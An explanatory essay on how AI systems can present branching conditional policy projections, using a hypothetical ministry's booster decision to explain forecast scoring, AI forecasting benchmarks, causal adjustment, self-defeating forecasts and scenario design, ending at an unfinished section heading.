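# How AI Systems Should Present Branching Conditional Futures to Policymakers

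## What a conditional projection is and what AI adds to it

A conditional projection is a statement of how likely an outcome is if a given condition holds. An example is "If the ministry offers boosters to every adult, there is a 22% chance that the hospitals run out of beds this winter." Governments use such projections to choose between policies, and until recently economists, epidemiologists and civil servants wrote nearly all of them. An AI system can now write one in minutes, and a policymaker who asks about several options will get several projections at once. The difficulty is presenting them so that officials can use them without becoming more confident than the evidence warrants.

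A forecast, unlike a conditional projection, describes what will happen without holding anything fixed, not even the government's own behaviour. A scenario describes something that could happen, and it may have no probability attached.

Which of these an official needs depends on the decision. A hospital manager setting the January rota needs a forecast, because her decision won't change how much flu there is. Someone checking whether the emergency plan would work during a strike in an epidemic needs a scenario, and can find out where the plan fails without knowing how likely that combination is. Much of a scenario's value comes from the process of creating it. Harford (2026) points out in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that scenario planning brings experts and decision-makers together to think in a structured way, which a finished document cannot replace. A minister choosing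 between two programmes needs conditional projections, at least one per programme, because the choice depends on the difference between them.

Such projections can go badly wrong, and it is hard to say by how much. In 2014 the UK's Ministry of Justice launched a £3.7 billion reform of probation that handed low- and medium-risk offenders to private companies. The ministry had projected £10.4 billion of economic benefit (Gilbert, 2026, *How AI can transform policymaking*). The share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, but the number of reoffences per reoffender rose by 22%, and ending the contracts early cost another £467 million. Nobody could observe the same years without the reform, so the size of the error can only be estimated.

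### A ministry plans for winter

In a hypothetical example, a health ministry can offer boosters to all adults (the broad policy) or only to the over-65s (the targeted policy). There is a 30% chance that a new variant of the virus will arrive, whichever policy the ministry chooses. A branch is one combination of a policy choice and outside events, together with its projection, so this example has four branches: each policy with and without the new variant. The ministry is worried that hospitals will exceed their capacity.

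| Chance that hospitals exceed capacity | New variant (30%) | No new variant (70%) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broad | 50% | 10% | 22% |
| Targeted | 75% | 25% | 40% |

The totals come from weighting each branch by how likely its outside events are:

- Broad: 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.15 + 0.07 = 0.22
- Targeted: 0.30 × 0.75 + 0.70 × 0.25 = 0.225 + 0.175 = 0.40

The 30% is a branch probability, the chance that the branch's outside events occur. The 50% is the chance of an outcome given that a branch occurs. An official who hears "there's a 30% chance" in a briefing needs to know which kind of probability it is.

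On these figures, the broad policy cuts the risk by 18 percentage points. Whether that is worth the cost of vaccinating everyone is for ministers to decide. By spring, the ministry will have seen the outcome of only one of the four branches. If it chooses the broad policy, no variant comes and the hospitals cope, that single outcome will be very weak evidence about whether the 10% estimate for that branch was right. There will be no outcome to compare with the 75% estimate for the opposite branch, in which the ministry chooses the other policy and a variant comes.

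### Scoring a forecaster

The standard measures of forecasting skill all rely on many forecasts. Calibration, for example, is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a forecaster gives 30% to each of twenty events, about six should happen; if eleven do, the forecaster's "30%" meant 55% in practice. A forecaster can be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated in one subject. An analysis of about a million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms found that crowd forecasts generally matched event rates across 12 domains but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026).

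Interval coverage, the equivalent measure for ranges, is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated range. Over 40 weeks, about 38 of the weekly admission counts should fall inside their 95% ranges. If only 30 do, coverage is 75% and the ranges were too narrow.

The Brier score grades each probability separately, as the squared gap between the probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better and a forecaster who always says "50%" scores 0.25. On the eve of the US Senate elections of November 2026, Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, gave the Democrat in Iowa a 52% chance of winning, while the prediction market Polymarket gave him 43%. He won, so Good Judgment scored (0.52 − 1)² = 0.23 and Polymarket scored (0.43 − 1)² = 0.32. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate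 Races* (2026) reports average scores over 16 races of 0.086 for Good Judgment and 0.101 for Polymarket, counting Alaska, then undecided, as a Democratic win.

The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what it believes. A forecaster who believes 22% expects a score of 0.172 from saying so and a worse 0.186 from saying 10%. (This assumes that the report does not affect the outcome. Advice to a ministry is supposed to affect things, which causes problems of its own.)

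Calibration alone is easy to achieve. Suppose two forecasters make predictions for many winters under the broad policy. One says 22% every year. The other waits to see whether the variant has arrived, then says 50% if it has and 10% if it hasn't. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first averages a Brier score of 0.172 and the second 0.138, where lower is better. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) applies the usual decomposition of such scores to AI forecasts, separating calibration from resolution, the ability to tell likelier cases from less likely ones. Since both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, the gap of 0.034 comes entirely from resolution.

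For numerical forecasts, the equivalent is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the Brier score over every threshold. Suppose the ministry's model gives a 20% chance that peak demand is 8,000 beds, 50% for 9,000 and 30% for 10,000, and the peak turns out to be 10,000. The model gave a 20% chance to "8,000 or fewer" and 70% to "9,000 or fewer", both of which proved false. Squaring these probabilities gives penalties of 0.04 and 0.49, so the CRPS is 0.53 thousand beds. A single prediction of 9,000 would have scored 1 thousand, its absolute error, which is worse than the model's score because it gave no probability to 10,000.

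### How well AI systems forecast ordinary questions

The most cited measure of AI forecasting is ForecastBench, a rolling test introduced by Karger, Bastani and colleagues and run by the Forecasting Research Institute. It scores answers to yes/no questions about future events as the outcomes become known. Half of the questions are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from series such as share prices and conflict records, and half are "market" questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The test compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments. In the first results, the superforecasters clearly beat the best language model (a text-producing AI system such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude).

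By July 2026 that lead had probably gone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. The test assumed equal accuracy and calculated the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed. This p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the others, too high to reject equality. That does not prove the accuracy was equal, and the institute claimed only that parity was likely.

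ForecastBench reports scores as (1 − √Brier score) × 100, a scale that *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, calls the Brier Index. A forecaster with perfect foresight scores 100, and one who always answers 50% scores 50. In October 2026 Harford put the typical superforecaster at 68.9, the best specialised AI at 68.8, an ordinary person at 62.8 and an untuned language model at a little over 61. A forecaster would score 69 by giving a 69% probability to everything that goes on to happen and 31% to everything that doesn't, so a score of 69 does not mean that 69% of the answers were right.

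How good that is depends on how predictable the questions are. Even someone who knew the ministry's true chances exactly, and knew whether the variant had come, would average a Brier score of 0.138 under the broad policy, which is 63 on the index. The gap between that and a perfect score is due to chance.

A ministry that paid forecasters by their index on each question would reward them for exaggerating. On a single question, a forecaster who believes the probability is 70% expects an index of 58 from saying 70% and 70 from saying 100%. Kučinskas and colleagues wrote that the index is strictly proper, like the Brier score, but the Forecasting Research Institute conceded the error when a reader queried it. The leaderboard ranking is unaffected because the Brier scores are averaged before they are converted to the index, which preserves their order.

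The parity finding has met two serious objections. First, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters' results come from one session in July 2024, when they worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although superforecasters do better in teams. Second, the newest AI systems answered entirely different questions from the superforecasters, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had already acknowledged. The institute adjusts statistically for differences in difficulty, but warns that this adjustment grows less reliable with time.

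The other objection is that ForecastBench gives the systems a decent estimate of the answer. On market questions, it shows participants the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. The institute found that GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, gave forecasts that correlated 0.994 with those prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* cites this finding against the benchmark.

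*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of 423,396 forecasts with the code attached, compares forecasters' scores with what they would have earned by copying the market price. Both the humans and the AI systems could see that price. On the market questions, submitting the displayed price unchanged would earn about 70.9, and submitting the newer price from the day forecasts were due would earn 72.3. Cassi's system scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6, so neither appears to have merely copied the price. But 442 of the 527 entrants did worse than the displayed price, and none demonstrably beat it after correction for multiple testing. The benchmark's simple baseline models scored 68.1 with the price, but without it they scored 51.5, barely better than a coin flip.

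Live contests run by Metaculus, a forecasting site, avoid the worst of both problems. In spring 2026, a team of ten bots and a team of ten professional forecasters answered the same 99 questions, with the professionals' answers hidden from the bots. The bots finished 1.25 points per question behind, compared with 20 in the previous contest, in mid-2025. The 95% interval for the spring result ran from 4.87 points behind to 2.37 ahead. In the summer round the gap was 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from chance, although Wilson (2026) notes in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who now works with an AI forecasting firm, withdrew his view of a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions.

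The institute promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, which would resolve the objection to the 2024 baseline. No results seem to have appeared by early December. Until they do, the Metaculus contests are the stronger evidence, and they also suggest that the best AI systems forecast about as well as the best people on ordinary questions.

### Why that skill may not carry over to "what if"

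The only direct comparison of AI performance on conditional and ordinary questions is reported secondhand in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). According to that report, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier and found them significantly worse on conditional questions, as if they had not quite grasped the concept. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the experts Alexander spoke to still thought AI was behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. They expected gradual improvement and had a new test under way.

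There are two reasons to expect a gap even in a system that understands the word "if". First, ordinary questions reward betting that things will stay as they are, and Metaculus's standard instructions to its own bots include the advice that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo. A new policy is meant to change the status quo. Second, there is no market price for what the ministry's hospitals would look like under a booster campaign that it may never run, and the baseline models' drop to 51.5 suggests how much some systems rely on market prices.

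The most fundamental reason is about causation. Suppose we have a record of 1,000 past winters in which the chances exactly matched those in the ministry's table, but ministries tended to go broad once they saw a variant coming. They went broad in 80% of winters with a variant and 20% of winters without one.

| | Broad: overloads / winters | Targeted: overloads / winters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variant | 120 / 240 | 45 / 60 |
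| No variant | 14 / 140 | 140 / 560 |
| All winters | 134 / 380 (35%) | 185 / 620 (30%) |

Hospitals overflowed more often in the broad winters, although the broad policy lowers the risk in every row. The 35% is an observational conditional, P(overload | broad), which is how often overload occurs in cases where the policy is observed. The ministry needs the interventional conditional, P(overload | do(broad)), which is how often overload would occur if someone introduced the policy, and that is still 22%. On the 380 broad winters, an AI system that answered "35%" would get a better Brier score (0.228) than one that answered "22%" (0.246), but it would steer the ministry to the wrong policy. High scores on ordinary questions cannot rule out this error, because answering those questions never requires the interventional conditional.

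Splitting the record by variant fixes the problem here, and AI makes it practical to do this with many variables. Alexander notes that ten yes/no background variables make 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human panel but affordable with AI. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* described asking one commercial system whether US respiratory infections would halve by 2040. The system estimated a 7% chance after five minutes, citing 212 sources, for $8. A rival product gave 8.8% and a human superforecaster 5–10%. At that price, all 1,024 combinations would cost about $8,200, or less if the system shared its research between them.

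Companies already sell conditional forecasts. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* advertises that the system forecasts both branches together to keep them coherent, since separate runs might be inconsistent with each other. Coherence is useful, but coherent branches can still all be wrong. Alexander knows of no study of how well the many-variable method works, and the method can correct only for variables that somebody thought to include. Researchers have begun to test causal forecasts in simulated worlds, where they can replay the same history with one thing changed. *CivWorldBench* (2026), one such test, warns that success there does not validate policy recommendations for human societies.

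A language model may also be poorly suited to part of the work. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) finds no proof that language models extrapolate series of numbers better than specialised models, and cites an experiment in which removing the language model from several forecasting systems left their accuracy unchanged or improved it. To project weekly admissions, the ministry would do better to keep its epidemiological model and use the language model to gather evidence, propose branches and explain the results.

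### What governments use AI for now

Current practice in the UK is more modest. Policy Atlas, a tool from the British charity Nesta, finds and summarises evidence on policies that other countries have tried. *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Kanders, 2026) reports that pilots have so far given the tool to 40 people in the UK's health department and ten in the Cabinet Office, who valued it most for scoping options quickly. One research officer at the health department said it saved a lot of time finding evidence but none weighing it. The tool helps officials list options, which is a step before projecting what each option would do.

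Officials also told Nesta's researchers that they wanted help with spending decisions, where the Treasury has to test what a proposed programme will deliver. A former adviser at No. 10 wanted something that could show an intervention works before anyone writes a note to the Prime Minister. Busy officials who want one line they can defend will be tempted by a single number presented with confidence.

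One danger is false precision, or stating a figure or range more precisely than the evidence allows. A system would do this if it reported a 22.4% risk of overload based on a guessed 30% probability for the variant. The other is automation bias, in which people follow a machine's output when their own information or judgement should have made them question it. Astral Codex Ten expects false precision to lead to automation bias. It predicts that people who find "11%" laughably exact from a pundit will accept it from an AI, because they have learned from science fiction that machines think that way.

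## Writing the branches

A policymaker who asks "Should we offer boosters more widely?" leaves out most of what a projection needs: who would get them, when the offer would start, what policy it is being compared with, and what counts as hospitals failing to cope. If nobody specifies these details, an AI system will guess them, and two officials who word the question slightly differently may get projections for two different policies.

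### From a question to a set of branches

It helps to start by sorting what varies between branches according to who controls it. *Scenario design for infectious disease projections* (Runge, Shea and colleagues, 2024) reviews 17 rounds of projections by the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which combines the work of many modelling teams. It distinguishes interventions, which a decision-maker at least partly controls, from uncertainties, which no decision-maker controls. The classification depends on the reader. A vaccination recommendation is a decision for the national agency that issues it but an uncertainty for a hospital. Vaccine coverage is hard to classify because it depends on both the campaign and whether people turn up. A ministry can decide to offer every adult a booster, but it can't decide that 70% of them will accept. A branch that begins "if 70% of adults have had a booster"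 assumes that the campaign has already worked, so it will make the policy look better than it should.

Each condition and each outcome needs an actor, a date and a threshold, so that people who disagree about the policy can still agree later on whether it happened.

| | As first asked | As written in the branch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy | "Go broad" | By 1 October the health ministry offers a free booster to every resident aged 18 or over, with appointments from 15 October |
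| Outside event | "A new variant" | By 15 December, a variant that was absent on 1 September makes up at least half of the samples that public laboratories sequence |
| Outcome | "Hospitals can't cope" | Patients outnumber staffed beds nationally on at least seven days between 1 December and the end of February |

The exact outcome also determines how to summarise a model's output. Runge and colleagues warn that averaging over simulations can hide the size of a peak. Suppose there are 9,000 staffed beds and the model simulates two winters. In one, demand peaks at 10,000 beds in December and is 6,000 in February. In the other, the two figures are swapped. Average demand is 8,000 in both months, which is below capacity, although the hospitals overflow in both winters. The AI system therefore has to check each simulated winter against the threshold and then count how many exceed it.

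The system should next state what the branches hold fixed, such as the number of staffed beds, how well the vaccine works and how fast immunity wanes. The Hub gave its modelling teams guidelines on vaccine efficacy in every round and often set bounds on waning. The government's own later behaviour is easier to forget. If the ministry would cancel routine operations in January once the wards filled up, a projection that assumes it won't respond will overstate the risk, probably by more in the worse branches. Either assumption is defensible, but officials need to know which one the projection makes. With a simulation model, it also helps to run both policies on the same sampled values for everything else, so that any difference in the results comes from the policy.

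There are always too many uncertainties to include, and the useful ones are those that could change the decision. Runge and colleagues recommend putting a decision on one axis and an uncertainty on the other, which they call a value-of-information design. Six of the Hub's 17 rounds did this. One of them, for autumn 2022, was close to the ministry's problem and compared age-restricted boosters with broader coverage. Policymakers' reactions prompted another round on whether to start earlier.

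In the ministry's case, the broad policy lowers the risk of overload with or without the variant. If boosters cost nothing, the variant would be irrelevant to the choice. But suppose ministers think the broad campaign is worth its cost only if it cuts the risk by at least 20 percentage points. It cuts the risk by 25 points with the variant (from 75% to 50%) and by 15 without it (from 25% to 10%), so the choice depends on the variant. The average cut is 18 points, so ministers who had to choose now would choose the targeted policy. If they could wait to find out whether the variant appears, they would choose the broad policy in the 30% of winters when it does, and the cut would exceed their threshold by 5 points. Waiting is therefore worth 0.30 × 5 = 1.5 points on average, minus any loss from starting late.

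Designers have usually picked the uncertainties by expert judgement or with a simplified model. An AI system that can run a thousand combinations for a few thousand dollars can vary all the uncertainties first. It can then show officials, whose reading time is still limited, only those that change the ranking or push the benefit across the ministers' threshold.

Finally, a set of branches needs signposts and an expiry date. A signpost is an observable event, named in advance, that shows which branch is happening or that the set is out of date. If the new variant reaches 5% of sequenced samples by 15 November, the ministry should start planning from the variant column. If under a third of invited adults have booked by then, and every branch assumed at least half would, the ministry needs a new set. This set should expire on 1 October in any case, because the broad policy as written won't be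 available after that.

The Hub took between 3 and 86 days to design a round of scenarios, with a median of 32.5, which is a good reason for a human team to keep using an old set. An AI system can redo a set in an afternoon. Whoever redoes it should log every change, as Runge and colleagues advise for successive rounds. Otherwise nobody will know whether the risk went up because of news about the virus or because someone changed an assumption about beds.

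### Asking the causal question

For the condition "if the ministry offers every adult a booster", what happened when others did so can be a misleading guide. Suppose the ministry has records of 100 region-winters (one region in one winter), and regions mostly chose their campaign after seeing how the winter had started.

| | Broad: overloaded / region-winters | Targeted: overloaded / region-winters |
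| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad start | 20 / 40 (50%) | 7 / 10 (70%) |
| Mild start | 1 / 10 (10%) | 8 / 40 (20%) |
| All | 21 / 50 (42%) | 15 / 50 (30%) |

Broad campaigns look worse overall but better in each row, as in the earlier record of 1,000 winters, because most of the regions that ran them were already in trouble. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. *Causal Probabilistic Programming via Magmadic Do-Notation* (Román, 2026) gives a medical example in which doctors systematically chose one of two treatments for the harder cases, which made that treatment look worse.

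The observational conditional, P(overload | broad), is the 42%. The interventional one, P(overload | do(broad)), is 30%, the rate if someone imposed a broad campaign everywhere. Both are weighted averages of the same two rates, and only the weights differ. The observational figure weights each kind of start by how common it was among the regions that chose that policy, while the interventional figure weights it by how common it was among all regions:

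- Broad, observed: 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%
- Broad, imposed: 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30%
- Targeted, observed: 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 20% = 30%
- Targeted, imposed: 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 20% = 45%

In symbols, P(Y | do(A)) = Σ P(Y | A, z) P(z), where z is the kind of start. Replacing P(z) with P(z | A) gives the observational version. These are regional rates, so they needn't match the ministry's national 22% and 40%. If this winter has already started badly, the ministry should skip the averaging and compare 50% with 70%.

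The start of winter is a confounder, meaning it affects both which policy a region chooses and how the region fares. But adjusting for everything in the database would be a mistake. A broad campaign works by getting more people vaccinated, so comparing only regions with equal uptake would remove the effect the ministry wants to measure.

Prediction markets don't solve this problem. In a conditional market, traders bet on overload given a broad campaign and get their money back if the campaign never happens. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* points out that even a perfect price gives the probability of the outcome when the condition is observed, which can differ from the probability when someone brings the condition about. If traders expect the ministry to run a broad campaign only after seeing alarming data, the price will reflect that data as well as the campaign's effect. An AI system that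 relies on such prices will repeat the error.

The wording of an official's request makes a large difference to whether a model points out weak causal evidence. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four leading models six business cases in which a correlation fell short of proving a cause. Depending on the model, 92–100% of answers named a specific problem, such as confounding, when the prompt asked for an academic examination, but only 7–18% did when it asked for management advice. A one-sentence follow-up asking the model to reconsider in terms of causal relationships raised the share to 73–100%.

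The size of the drop may not carry over to policy advice. All the prompts were in Japanese, and all the cases were about firms adopting AI. One of the tested models also graded the answers, and Okumura checked only 50 of the 480 by hand. Still, five of the six advice prompts were worded as if the decision were more or less settled, as officials' questions tend to be, and just 1 of the 200 answers to them raised a specific causal problem. The sixth was about how the firm should judge the evidence, and 34 of the 40 answers to it raised one.

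Naming the likely confounder helps too. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on causal problems in five wordings, ranging from explicit instructions on what to adjust for to no hints. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 61% on the easiest wording and 18% on the hardest.

Those models are old now, but current ones show something similar. In *ACED*, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested models in simulated worlds where the researchers knew exactly what caused what. When the question named the comparison to make, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 got everything right, but GPT-6 Astra got only 62%. In a harder test, the models had to find out why a simulated production system was failing. They could run up to 15 experiments, which a ministry can't do on its hospitals. GPT-6 Astra did best on this test, but it produced both a working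 repair and a sound explanation in only 43% of cases. Where the raw data pointed the wrong way, as they do in the ministry's record, its repair worked 56% of the time.

So it is safer to spell out the comparison. A request for the ministry might read:

> Compare running a broad campaign in all the regions next winter with running a targeted campaign in all of them. For each, estimate the share of regions that would overflow. First list the reasons regions chose broad campaigns in the past, and adjust for any that also affect overload. Do not adjust for anything the campaign itself changes.

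Ordinary code can do the final sum, as in *PROPHET* (2025), an AI forecasting benchmark. *PROPHET* treats language models as good at estimating observational probabilities but too weak to produce interventional ones directly, so it takes the observational probabilities from the model and computes the interventional ones with the adjustment formula.

An official who receives "30% against 45%" should also see the raw 42% and 30%, partly because an opponent of the policy will find them. She should be told that the ranking reversed when the system adjusted for the start of winter. She also needs the counts, because the 70% is based on ten region-winters. The adjustment removed a bias, but 100 region-winters are still weak evidence, and the 95% interval for the broad policy's 15-point advantage runs from about 5 points worse to 35 points better.

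The system must also disclose its assumption that, among regions with the same kind of start, no other factor made some both more likely to run a broad campaign and less likely to overflow. The record cannot confirm this. Better hospital staffing, for example, could have had both effects. If staffing alone made overflow 15 points less likely, the broad campaigns achieved nothing. This worry would largely disappear if the ministry had assigned campaigns to regions by lottery.

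### Forecasts that defeat themselves

Suppose the ministry asks for a plain forecast of overload instead, and will adopt the broad policy if the forecast is above 30% and keep the targeted one otherwise. On the national figures, the risk is 22% under the broad policy and 40% under the targeted one. No forecast the AI system gives can match the resulting risk, because any forecast above 30% leads to a risk of 22%, and any forecast of 30% or less leads to a risk of 40%.

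*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) defines a forecast F as correct if F = P(Y | do(F)), meaning that it matches the probability of the outcome after the forecast has had its effect. A self-defeating forecast fails this test because of its own effect on the outcome. The paper's example is a warning of rising COVID-19 cases that leads policymakers to impose social distancing, which keeps cases down.

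If the response is more gradual, one forecast can still come true. If the ministry widened eligibility in proportion to the forecast, so that each percentage point of forecast risk lowered the actual risk by half a point from a starting level of 40%, a forecast of 26.7% would be correct. But ministers still couldn't learn from that forecast how much widening eligibility lowers the risk.

The solution is to forecast each branch. "22% if broad, 40% if targeted" stays correct whichever policy the ministry picks after reading it. Boeken and colleagues call such a target forecast-invariant, meaning that once the action A is given, the forecast F makes no further difference to the outcome Y, or P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A). In their first theorem, they prove that if we know only which variables influence which, we can be sure that a correct conditional forecast exists only if the forecast and the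 outcome are d-separated given the action, meaning that no connection between them remains. This holds if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action and nothing else drives both the action and the outcome.

Publication can break the first of those requirements. Suppose the ministry publishes the projections and stays targeted, but the 40% frightens people into avoiding crowds, and the true risk falls to 33%. The 40% was then wrong even as a conditional projection. Publishing 33% might have been wrong too, since it would have frightened fewer people. Boeken and colleagues mention drivers who change route after a forecast of heavy traffic and investors who react to a grim economic outlook, and neither effect depends on a government decision.

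The ministry could keep the projections confidential until it has decided, though that only helps if they stay confidential afterwards. It could also write the public's behaviour into the condition, as in "if the ministry stays targeted and people mix as much as they did last winter". The theorem allows a condition made of several variables. But the ministry would then also have to judge how much people will mix, and the projection would no longer cover a winter in which people get scared. For weekly bed planning, a simpler option is to forecast only a week or two ahead, which leaves little time for anyone's reaction to matter.

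The second requirement can fail even when nobody outside the ministry sees the forecast. Take the regional rates, and suppose the ministry goes broad after either an alarming forecast or a bad start to the winter. After an alarming forecast, it goes broad however the winter starts, and 30% of those broad winters end in overload. After a reassuring forecast, it goes broad only if the start was bad, and 50% of those broad winters end in overload. So no single probability of overload is correct for "if broad", even though the forecast affects the hospitals only through the policy. Adding the start of the winter to the condition fixes this. The probability is then 50% if broad after a bad start and 10% if broad after a mild one, whatever the forecast was.

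A conditional forecast can also be right about the policy that the ministry adopts and badly wrong about the one it rejects. Boeken and colleagues separate observational correctness, which covers actions that could still occur once the forecast is out, from counterfactual correctness, which covers actions that the forecast has ruled out. If the system had reported "22% if broad, 90% if targeted", the ministry would have chosen the broad policy, the 22% would have been right, and no outcome would have tested the 90%. This makes it hard to reward a forecaster for honesty about both policies.

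### Which branches to show

Most sets of branches are small. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) describes the usual workshop, in which a few experts pick the two drivers of change they consider most uncertain and combine them into four scenarios. The ministry's two-by-two table has the same structure, with a policy in place of one driver. Four branches fit on a page, and each has a natural counterpart to compare it with.

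Only some comparisons between branches are fair. *EpiNarrate* (Datta, Venkatramanan and colleagues, 2026), a system that writes summaries of the Hub's projections, makes only matched comparisons, the simplest of which is between two branches that differ in exactly one respect. Without that rule, a summary could compare the risk under the broad policy when the variant is present (50%) with the risk under the targeted policy when it is absent (25%), and wrongly conclude from two correct numbers that wider boosters double the risk. Datta and colleagues added the rule because language models often invent statistics or get rankings backwards when they summarise large tables of projections directly.

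When an uncertainty is split into three levels, such as "no variant, moderate variant, severe variant", a hurried reader will probably treat the middle one as the forecast, although nothing in the design makes it the most likely. In the ministry's example, the most likely case is no variant, at 70%. Using two or four levels avoids the problem because there is no middle one to pick. If the decision needs three, the label should state why the middle one is included.

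Leaving out an option can steer a decision even when every statement in the briefing is true. Suppose the risk of overload would be 55% with no boosters. A briefing that compares only "boosters for all adults" with "no boosters" shows a cut of 33 points, well above the ministers' bar of 20. Compared with the targeted policy, the broad campaign cuts the risk by only 18 points, which is below the bar. A system can leave out the targeted policy by accident if it takes its options from the question, because an official who asks "What happens if we do this, and what if we don't?" hasn't mentioned it.

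The set should always include the current policy, and often a "do nothing" case as well, even when nobody would choose it. The Hub's first round, in December 2020, included a future with no vaccination, although the vaccine was already approved, because comparing it with the other futures showed the value of vaccination. The system should also list the options it considered and dropped, with a reason for each, so that officials can challenge those decisions.

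### Scenarios drafted by language models

Most of the 167 practitioners surveyed for the OECD's *AI in Strategic Foresight* were already using AI for tasks that included supporting scenario development. Many reported saving a lot of time, though some of that time goes to checking. The World Economic Forum's *What AI’s role in strategic foresight tells us about the future* (2025) reports worries that practitioners will spend more time validating than imagining, and that they will lose their own intuition for the work.

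The OECD's *Instant Scenarios* shows the appeal of writing scenarios with a language model. The undated guide is by two officials who had minutes for a job that normally takes weeks. They first mapped their own organisation, the partners it deals with and the wider forces it can't influence. They then used seven prompts to have a language model turn that map into a list of disruptive changes, four contrasting stories and a table of threats and opportunities. They considered the results good enough for informal discussion among critical colleagues, but not for official publications without thorough review. Their warning that such tools do no research is out of date, since current systems search and cite hundreds of sources. But a well-sourced story can still leave out an important possible future.

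According to Abdelwahed and colleagues, scenario planners want each scenario to be plausible, internally consistent, relevant to the decision and challenging to what the organisation expects. They also want the scenarios to differ in structure instead of being variations on one base case. Language models do well on plausibility. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), a study of AI agents in the workplace, workers rated risk scenarios that a language model had written for their own jobs. Their average scores were 4.03 out of 5 for plausibility but 2.96 for originality. An AI judge gave 1.80 for originality.

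Too little variety across a set of branches may be the bigger problem. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that sets of product ideas produced with AI help were more alike than sets that people produced alone. Nobody seems to have run the same comparison on policy scenarios. If the result carries over, a model asked for four futures will tend to produce four versions of the same future that differ only in their details, and asking for ten won't help much.

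The other weak point is that model-written narratives often contradict themselves even though they read smoothly, as Abdelwahed and colleagues note. A booster scenario might have the campaign finish in November with a vaccine that arrives in December. Their program, Polyscene, avoids this by using explicit rules about which events can follow which. It searches for every distinct ending that a limited number of events can reach. In a model of oil politics, one rule is that an embargo can stay in force only while the producers' cartel holds together, so the program rejects any story in which the embargo outlasts the cartel.

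A test of Polyscene covered six countries as they stood on 1 January 2021 and allowed up to five events. The program produced eight scenarios, and five of the 15 possible pairs of countries went to war in at least one of them. Those five included all three pairs that actually went to war over the next five years. Five pairs picked at random would include all three about 2% of the time. However, the designers wrote the rules knowing which wars had happened, so the test can't show how the program would have done in 2021. A similar exercise on shipping included the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal and the later diversions from the Red Sea, but missed the factory stoppages of January 2024.

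The ministry can divide the work the same way without using the software. A language model can propose drivers and turn the finished branches into readable prose, while a short program lists the combinations and removes the impossible ones. Officials should write down their own options and worries before they read the model's draft, because otherwise everyone will just edit the model's list.

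## Whether to give each branch a probability

The ministry's table gives the variant a probability of 30%. Many professional scenario writers would delete that number, describe one winter with the variant and one without it, and ask officials to plan for both. Their critics reply that officials will then supply their own probability, often without noticing, and that it will often be a bad one.

### The case for leaving probabilities out

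Pierre Wack, who helped bring scenario planning to the oil company Shell in the early 1970s, wanted scenarios to change how managers saw the world. A manager who hears that an oil shock has a 10% chance can stop thinking about it, but explaining what the company would do in an oil shock requires thinking it through. Peter Schwartz, who ran Shell's scenario team in the 1980s, advised against assigning probabilities to scenarios because managers would be tempted to take only the most likely one seriously.

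Planners also argue that nobody knows the odds. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), a set of five futures for AI released in 2025, warns that "They are not predictions". The office's update, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), describes five futures that range from "Slow Burn", in which progress slows, to "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The update puts estimates of likelihood outside its scope and argues that calculating probabilities cannot resolve this kind of uncertainty.

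Probabilities for these five futures would also be hard to define. The futures overlap, since the office expects the real one to combine elements of several, so their probabilities needn't add up to 100%. They also leave out any action by the UK government, although the first set of scenarios describes government inaction as implausible. The ministry's branches avoid both problems because the variant either makes up half of the sequenced samples by 15 December or doesn't, and its chance of doing so is the same under both policies.

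Even so, departments can hardly use the AI scenarios without thinking about likelihood. One question the office wants them to ask is whether a proposal makes certain scenarios more likely (Global Government Forum, *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*, 2026). Central banks have the same difficulty. *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (Adrian, Giannone and colleagues, 2026) observes that policymakers who see an adverse scenario naturally ask whether it warrants a response, and that they can't answer this from the scenario alone.

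### What happened to the climate scenarios

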